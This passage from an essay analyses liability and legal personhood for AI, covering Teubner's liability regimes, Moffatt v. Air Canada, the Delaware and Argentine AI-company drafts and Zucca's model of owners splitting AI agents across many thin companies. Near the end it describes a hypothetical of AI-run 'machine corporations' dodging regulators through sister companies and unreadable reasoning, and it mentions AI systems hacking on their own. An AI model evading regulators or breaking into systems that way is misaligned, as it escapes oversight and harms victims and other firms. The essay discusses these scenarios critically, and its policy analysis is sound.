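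In their view, responsibility requires the ability to weigh reasons and act on the better ones, which in turn requires what they called strong autonomy, the ability to set one's own goals. In their example, a nurse named Georg grows dissatisfied with the health system and retrains as a gardener. Someone could reprogram a care robot to garden, but the robot would not decide on its own to change profession. They did not expect AI systems to have strong autonomy in the foreseeable future.

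They also separated autonomy from unpredictability. People in long relationships can often predict each other's reactions, but nobody concludes that either partner lacks autonomy. No one can say exactly when Vesuvius will erupt or when a radioactive atom will decay, yet neither is autonomous. This is a good reply to anyone who infers a mind from surprising behaviour. Teubner, though, used unpredictability to mark where the law needs a special rule, and did not claim that it showed free will.

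One of their supporting arguments fails. They wrote that no algorithm can prove all the logical truths of first-order predicate logic, and concluded that weighing reasons cannot be a purely mechanical process. A mechanical procedure can list all of these truths, although no algorithm can decide, for every formula, whether it is one of them. There is no evidence that humans can do this either.

The rest of the paper makes a strong case against blaming or punishing machines, but whether they could owe damages is a separate question. Companies owe damages without having a conscience, and Staudacher and Nida-Rümelin noted that the law already has forms of liability without fault. They addressed the practical case for electronic persons in a footnote. If the aim is only to compensate victims, they wrote, a machine has no money of its own to contribute, and a fund can exist without an electronic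 person. This is a stronger objection to the proposal than the theory of free will.

### Separate rules for actants, hybrids and crowds

Teubner and the private lawyer Anna Beckers turned the three risks into detailed rules in their 2021 book *Three Liability Regimes for Artificial Intelligence*. *Responsibility for Algorithmic Misconduct* (Beckers and Teubner 2023) restated the rules and applied them to three cases. A court would use the enterprise rule only if vicarious liability did not fit, and a fund only if neither did.

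| Regime | When it applies | Who pays | Status of the software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicarious liability, for actants | Someone delegates a task that requires autonomous decisions, and the program breaches a duty in a way no programmer could foresee or explain | The user or operator alone | Limited legal personhood |
| Enterprise liability, for hybrids | People and software together take an unlawful decision that nobody can attribute to either | Primarily the producer, who can recover shares from the others according to their profit and control | Member of a network |
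| Collective fund, for crowds | Interconnected programs together cause harm through a breach of duty | The industry, through contributions based mainly on market share | Part of a risk pool |

Beckers and Teubner's example of an actant was K1, a computer that searched online sources for investor mood and traded on its predictions. The Hong Kong businessman Samathur Li lost more than $20 million on 14 February 2018 because of a stop-loss order, an instruction to sell once a price falls to a set level. He sued the broker Raffaele Costa for $23 million. If Li could not prove that Costa had breached a duty, Beckers and Teubner would treat K1 as Costa's agent and make Costa liable for K1's breach. They thought courts could recognise this limited capacity without new legislation, as courts had done for some human associations.

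The example for hybrids was adapted from the Panama Papers, the leaked documents that journalists searched with the help of software. Suppose that the journalists and the software work properly, but together they accuse an innocent company. The company could sue whoever is at the centre of the network, either the news organisation or the producer of the software. The example for crowds was the flash crash of 2010, in which a trader's false orders set off a chain reaction among similar trading programs. A fund paid for by market participants would compensate the victims, and the regulator could order firms to slow their programs down or, as a last resort, shut them off.

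The rules depend heavily on breach, but Beckers and Teubner did not apply this condition consistently. They insisted that losses from ordinary market volatility should not be compensated from the fund, yet they called K1's stop-loss order unlawful without identifying the duty it had violated. Losing money on a trade is not in itself a breach, whether the trader is a computer or a human broker. A court needs a standard for what a competent program would have done in order to distinguish a wrong decision from an unlucky one.

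Beckers and Teubner rejected the electronic person as a general solution. They thought that full personhood would make sense only if algorithms became economic actors pursuing their own interests, and that in a network of many programs a victim could not identify the responsible electronic person. In the same year, Dimitrios Linardatos used the concept of the actant to outline an electronic person in *Autonome und vernetzte Aktanten im Zivilrecht* (2021). Lawyers who start from Latour's term can therefore conclude either that the operator should pay or that a separate entity should.

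### One loss under four rules

An invented case shows how much a client's compensation can depend on the liability rule. A trading firm uses a software agent to sell a client's surplus steel. The firm has tested the agent, set limits and monitored it properly. For reasons that nobody can reconstruct, the agent accepts offers far below the market price, and the client loses €500,000. The table shows what the client would recover in this case and in a second version, where the firm caused the loss by skipping the tests. It assumes that the firm can pay and that the electronic person replaces the firm as the only party liable.

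| Rule | Careful firm | Careless firm |
|---|---|---|
| The firm is liable only for its own fault | €0 | €500,000 |
| The firm is vicariously liable for the agent | €500,000 if the agent's conduct counts as a breach, otherwise €0 | €500,000 |
| The agent is an electronic person holding €50,000 | €50,000 | €50,000 |
| The firm is strictly liable, including for financial loss | €500,000 | €500,000 |

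The liability-shield objection applies only to the electronic person, the one arrangement in which a new entity replaces the firm as debtor. Even there, its force depends on what the client would have received under the fault rule. The client gets €50,000 more than under that rule if the firm was careful, but €450,000 less if it was careless, and the careless firm has saved that amount by neglecting its tests. A statute could prevent this by keeping the firm liable for its own fault or by requiring enough insurance to cover the whole loss.

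Teubner's vicarious liability shields nobody, but the client still has to prove a breach. Selling far below the market price would probably be a breach, since it would be one for a human broker. If the agent had sold at the market price and the price of steel had risen the next day, the client would recover nothing. Under strict liability the firm might have to pay even then, which would make it insure its client against bad luck. Beckers and Teubner objected to strict liability for this reason.

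A legislature could avoid that result by making the firm strictly liable only when the agent does something that would be a breach if a human did it. The client would then receive the same amount as under vicarious liability, and the agent would need no legal status. This supports Auer's view that the status is unnecessary, although she did not propose such a statute. She agreed with Teubner that software did not yet need a special strict liability rule, and expected stricter duties of care and changes in the burden of proof to solve much of the problem.

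## Testing the liability-shield argument in courts, statutes and economics, 2022 to 2026

As *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes, no AI system has yet received legal personhood. The electronic person in the steel example therefore has no real counterpart, and nobody can count victims who went uncompensated because of AI personhood. The available evidence is less direct. One company tried to disclaim what its chatbot had told a customer, several legislatures have banned AI personhood, two governments have drafted laws for companies that software would run, and an economist has used a model to predict how owners would use such entities.

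### A chatbot's advice on bereavement fares

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt booked a flight with Air Canada after a grandmother's death. The chatbot on the airline's website suggested Moffatt could apply for the cheaper bereavement fare afterwards, but Air Canada's employees later said the airline did not allow this. Moffatt claimed the difference before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. Law360 Canada's *Court rejects Air Canada’s ‘remarkable’ denial of liability* gives the difference as $880.

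Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". On 14 February 2024, it held that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site (summarised in Barry Sookman, 2024). Moffatt won about $650 in damages.

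*Moffatt v. Air Canada* is the clearest example of the shield failing in court, but it was an easy case. The phrase "separate legal entity" was the tribunal's interpretation of an argument the airline never explained. An employee represented Air Canada and apparently offered no evidence about who had designed the chatbot. Even if the chatbot had legally been an agent, the airline would normally have been liable for what the chatbot told customers.

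Moffatt also won under a fault rule, negligent misrepresentation. The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. An airline that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might have won without any argument about legal personality. The decision therefore gives little help to people harmed by a careful company's software.

### What a ban on personhood changes

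In 2022 Idaho's legislature banned granting personhood to artificial intelligence, animals, environmental elements or inanimate objects. North Dakota excluded the same things from its definition of a "person" in 2023. In 2024 Utah prohibited its public bodies from granting or recognising legal personhood for AI, bodies of water, plants or the weather. Legislators evidently had cases like the Whanganui River in mind as well as AI. By 2026 at least four states had such bans, according to *The Rights Monster* (2026), a paper by Erik Hoel of Bicameral Labs and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute.

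In the steel example, a ban rules out the electronic person but leaves the other rules unchanged. The client of a careful firm still gets nothing under a fault rule, because denying personhood to the software makes no one else liable. A broad ban could even stop a court from giving software the limited capacity that Teubner wanted as a way to make the operator pay.

A ban also doesn't stop anyone from putting an ordinary company between themselves and their software. Koops and colleagues had suggested this in 2010. In 2016 the legal scholar Shawn Bayern argued that a limited liability company's operating agreement could give legal effect to an algorithm's decisions, letting software direct the company without any new statute. Lynn LoPucki warned in 2018 that regulators would not be able to reach such entities effectively. Markovic (2026) points out in *AI-run companies could copy themselves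 to dodge the law* that the state bans offer little protection here, because the legal person is the company and not the program.

California's statute AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, is narrower and bears more directly on who pays. It bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm on its own. They can still dispute causation and foreseeability, so a careful firm may still win if its software did something nobody could have expected. A Kentucky proposal of September 2026 would stop people from using AI as a shield from criminal liability.

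### Producers in the European Union

The EU continued to follow its expert group's 2019 recommendations by changing the liability of people and companies. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software, including AI systems, as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. The manufacturer of a defective product must compensate victims whether or not it was at fault, and a court deciding whether a product is defective can consider its ability to keep learning after sale. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can claim against the importer or certain other businesses in the supply chain, which makes it harder to avoid liability by using a foreign shell company.

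Courts can also help victims prove their case by ordering the defendant to disclose evidence, and by presuming a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove one. This matters for software whose decisions nobody can reconstruct. The claimant must still show that a defect was at least likely, and manufacturers can generally escape liability for defects that the science of the time could not have revealed.

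The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and loss of private data. It would help a pedestrian hit by a delivery robot, but not the steel firm's client, whose loss is purely financial. Teubner had raised the same objection to strict liability in 2019.

In 2022 the European Commission also proposed the AI Liability Directive, which covered fault-based claims. It would have let courts presume, in certain cases, that a defendant's breach of duty had caused the AI system's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement. Claims against careless users of AI therefore remain largely a matter of national law. A victim who cannot show how the carelessness led to the loss may get nothing, even though AI systems have not been made legal persons.

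### Delaware's draft and its shield

Delaware's plan comes closest to what the critics of electronic persons feared. The state, where nearly 2.3 million businesses are registered, is considering an "artificial intelligence company" (AIC) managed by an AI agent. Nobody had yet introduced the draft in the legislature when *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) described it on 19 November. Its backers wrote in Fortune (2026) that a legal form creates "a defined target to which responsibility and damages can attach".

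The June 2026 text of the Delaware House of Representatives' *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026) contains an explicit liability shield. Each AIC has a single owner, called the member, who is not liable for the company's debts merely because of owning it. If the AIC was "adequately capitalized" at the time of the act in question, a claimant cannot hold the member liable by arguing that the company was the member's instrument or by relying on the law of agency. Both are usual ways to hold the person behind a company liable, and the second resembles the vicarious liability that Beckers and Teubner proposed.

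The shield has conditions. An AIC must have enough capital for its business, and its assets must exceed its liabilities by a minimum set by the Secretary of State. The member still has to pay if they used the company for fraud or a wilful breach of the law, or let it do business that they should have known was outside its stated purpose. Other laws can also make the member liable for their own conduct. A firm that put its steel-selling agent into an AIC without testing the agent might therefore still owe the client the full €500,000, which would avoid the worst result in the earlier example.

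Two provisions on capital seem to conflict. The member must add money as needed to keep the AIC adequately capitalised, and a creditor of the AIC can enforce that duty. Read literally, this duty would oblige the member of a small AIC to cover the shortfall on a €5 million judgment against it. Yet under the draft, the member is not liable for the company's debts "by way of contribution or otherwise". Unless the legislature resolves the conflict first, a court would have to decide whether the liability shield is strong or very weak.

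The draft also makes some claims easier to win, because it presumes that an AI agent intended its acts and their reasonably foreseeable consequences. But outsiders would find it hard to check whether a company had enough capital, because the draft exempts the records that participants submit from the state's freedom of information law. On 26 October, James Comer, chairman of the US House Oversight Committee, asked Delaware's governor for documents about the plan, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026).

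### What Milei proposed

Argentina's president, Javier Milei, went further, at least in how he presented his plan. In May 2026 his government sent Congress a bill to replace the country's 1972 companies law. It would create "non-human corporations" run by AI agents or robots, in which human shareholders "are not required", as Milei put it in an op-ed quoted by Futurism.

According to The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026), the bill requires even the most autonomous type of company to have a human legal representative and a human promoter with unlimited liability for its obligations at formation. A director who sets up or supervises the AI remains answerable for what it does. If the promoter's liability covers only obligations from the founding stage, it may be worth little to someone the company harms years later. The bill was still before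 Congress in July.

The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected that removing an accountable human creates the kind of liability gap that company law exists to prevent. Milei replied on 18 June in Presidencia de la Nación's *Legal personhood for AI companies* (2026) that if AI-run firms are riskier than others, claimants need identifiable assets even more. He would rather have "a net worth against which I can establish claim" than no protection.

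That is a fair description of what a well-funded company offers, but claimants sometimes have protection without one. Milei's own op-ed cited *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO*, a 2023 case in which a federal court in California found that an organisation run through blockchain software could count as a general partnership. PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* explains that this classification removed limited liability. Milei regarded the ruling as a failure of existing law, but it helped claimants because they could seek the partners' own money. Giving the organisation limited liability would take that away.

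Milei also found a contradiction in Harari's case. Harari had written that an AI cannot go to prison, but also that it would do anything to avoid bankruptcy, its equivalent of death. Milei concluded that AI firms would probably take fewer risks than human managers. That conclusion assumes that the program ends with the company, but if someone can run a copy in a new company the next day, bankruptcy does the program little harm.

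### Splitting one business into a hundred

Defenders of AI-run companies assume the company will have money. Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank examined that assumption in a November 2026 paper, whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026). Zucca treats personhood as a grant of limited liability and asks when owners would still take enough care. Unlike ordinary firms, AI entities cost almost nothing to create, so an owner can divide a business among many of them. Many also run on the same underlying model, so a single defect can make them all fail together.

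A hypothetical example shows the effect of each. An owner has €10 million and 100 AI agents. Each agent has a 1% chance per year of causing €5 million of harm, so the total expected harm is €5 million a year. The owner can keep the agents and the money in one company or split them among 100 companies, each with one agent and €100,000. In the first column below, the agents fail independently. In the second, they share a defect, so in any given year either all of them cause harm or none does.

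| Arrangement | Expected yearly payment, independent failures | Expected yearly payment, shared defect |
|---|---|---|
| One company with €10 million | About €4.5 million | €100,000 |
| 100 companies with €100,000 each | €100,000 | €100,000 |

If the agents fail independently, the single company usually has enough to pay. In a given year, there is about a 37% chance of no accidents, a 37% chance of one, which costs €5 million, and a 26% chance of two or more, which use up the whole €10 million. On average, victims recover about 90% of their losses. After the split, each accident still causes €5 million of harm, but the company responsible has only €100,000, so victims recover 2%. Larger groups help little, since 20 companies with five agents and €500,000 each would pay about €490,000 a year in total.

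The split also makes safety worth less to the owner. Suppose better testing would cost €1 million a year and halve the risk of an accident, preventing €2.5 million of expected harm. The single company would buy the tests because they would save it about €2.1 million in compensation, but the owner of the 100 companies would save only €50,000 and would not buy them. This is the liability shield that Bryson, Diamantis and Grant describe, and it arises whether the law calls the entities electronic persons or ordinary companies.

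A court could pierce the veil, but the earlier cases showed that victims cannot rely on that. Zucca proposes adding up the liability of all entities under common control, which would restore the first row of the table. Compulsory insurance could also work for independent failures. Insuring each agent for €5 million would cost at least €50,000 a year, so the owner would pay for the expected harm in advance and would have a reason to reduce that harm if the insurer rewarded good testing.

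Neither remedy is enough when the agents share a defect. If all 100 fail at once, the harm is €500 million, and €10 million covers 2% of it however the owner has arranged the companies. An insurer would have to pay for all the harm in the same year. Zucca therefore focuses on the model's developer, who can do most to prevent the defect but bears only a small fraction of the harm under current rules.

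Zucca compares this with securitisation, in which a lender sells on its loans and has to keep at least 5% of the risk. If a developer had to bear 5% of the €490 million that the owners could not pay, it would owe €24.5 million. In Zucca's model, the developer would have to bear nearly all of the €490 million. If nobody could observe its safety work, it would have to bear the full harm its defects cause. Capital rules borrowed from insurance may also leave shared failures uncovered. Under the 99.5% standard, an insurer needs enough capital to survive all but the worst one year in 200. If the chance of a shared failure were one in 250 a year, that rule would require no capital for it.

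The model identifies an incentive but does not measure how often owners act on it. That incentive matters for the Delaware draft because the draft assesses the capital of each AIC separately. During the pilot, splitting is limited because regulators would have to approve every test and the applicant must also be adequately capitalised. A permanent law without those checks would need a rule for companies with the same owner.

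### Machine corporations

Hoel and Aguirre extend the argument from compensation to law enforcement. They call companies that AI runs without human control "machine corporations". Markovic describes a scenario in which thousands of them register in the Marshall Islands and do business in the United States or the EU. When a regulator pursues one, the group goes to court, moves assets to sister companies and creates new companies to hold them. This resembles what security engineers call a Sybil attack, in which one actor operates many false identities, except that each identity would be a real company with the right to sue.

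The authors also expect weaker deterrence. A human manager who considers breaking the law faces a fine and possibly prison, whereas a machine corporation risks only a fine or dissolution. Prosecutors who need to prove intent might have to search millions or billions of documents containing the AI's reasoning, possibly in a form humans cannot read.

This scenario is hypothetical, and existing drafts already address parts of it. Delaware's would presume intent and require a human representative for the owner. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (October 2026) adds that states can dissolve the companies they create, so an AI-run corporation has no right to exist that would stop a government from shutting it down. That answers the fear that such a company could never be stopped, but dissolution does not compensate victims, and a regulator in one country cannot dissolve a company chartered in another,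 problems that copying makes worse.

Hoel (2026), in *Here on the threshold of an AI “rights monster”*, also worries that an AI running a company would in effect acquire the company's rights, including the right to spend money on elections, and use them to obtain more rights. That step is more speculative and depends on how far legislatures and courts would go. The worry also concerns political power more than unpaid debts.

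Hoel and Aguirre want every company to have at least one identifiable human with real control and responsibility. They would also register AI agents and make their decisions readable in court, so that the agents cannot serve as a shield against liability. They concede that they do not yet know how to stop people from taking money to act as the accountable human. A penniless nominee would satisfy the formal requirement but leave victims no better off, so the rule would also need to be backed by money or insurance.

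### Assigning duties separately

Other researchers accept the danger but reject the choice between full personhood and none. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) treat personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that societies grant to solve practical problems. They argue that societies can grant the parts separately. One use they suggest is making contracts with AI easier by creating an "individual" that others can sanction.

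This is close to Teubner's degrees of legal status, and it answers Hoel and Aguirre's fear that one right must lead to the rest, at least as a matter of legal design. It leaves open which parts a legislature should combine. A duty to pay damages without a duty to hold assets would create the hundred empty companies of the example. A liability shield can also easily become part of the combination. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes "A-corps", companies that would give AI agents a legal identity, and favours limited liability for their human owners by default, as with other corporations. An A-corp could not escape a claim by arguing that one of its AI subagents had exceeded its authority, but the owners' personal assets would be protected.

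Critics of personhood answer that the law doesn't need a new entity. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) warns that developers could program autonomy into systems, disclaim control and hide behind "synthetic fronts". *Operational Agency* (2026) distinguishes an "opaque" fiction, in which a machine has its own rights and duties, from a permeable one that would help courts trace culpability in AI systems.

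Supporters of a new status reply that the existing categories no longer fit. Brensing (2026), in *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI*, argues that the division between legal subjects and objects does not suit autonomous, goal-directed systems, and that it leaves actions nobody can satisfactorily attribute to a developer, operator or user. Hoel and Aguirre oppose personhood but see a similar difficulty, since AI systems can commit crimes such as hacking on their own and it is unclear who is then accountable. If a model broke into another firm's computers during a test, its developer might say the model had acted recklessly, but a regulator would still question the developer.
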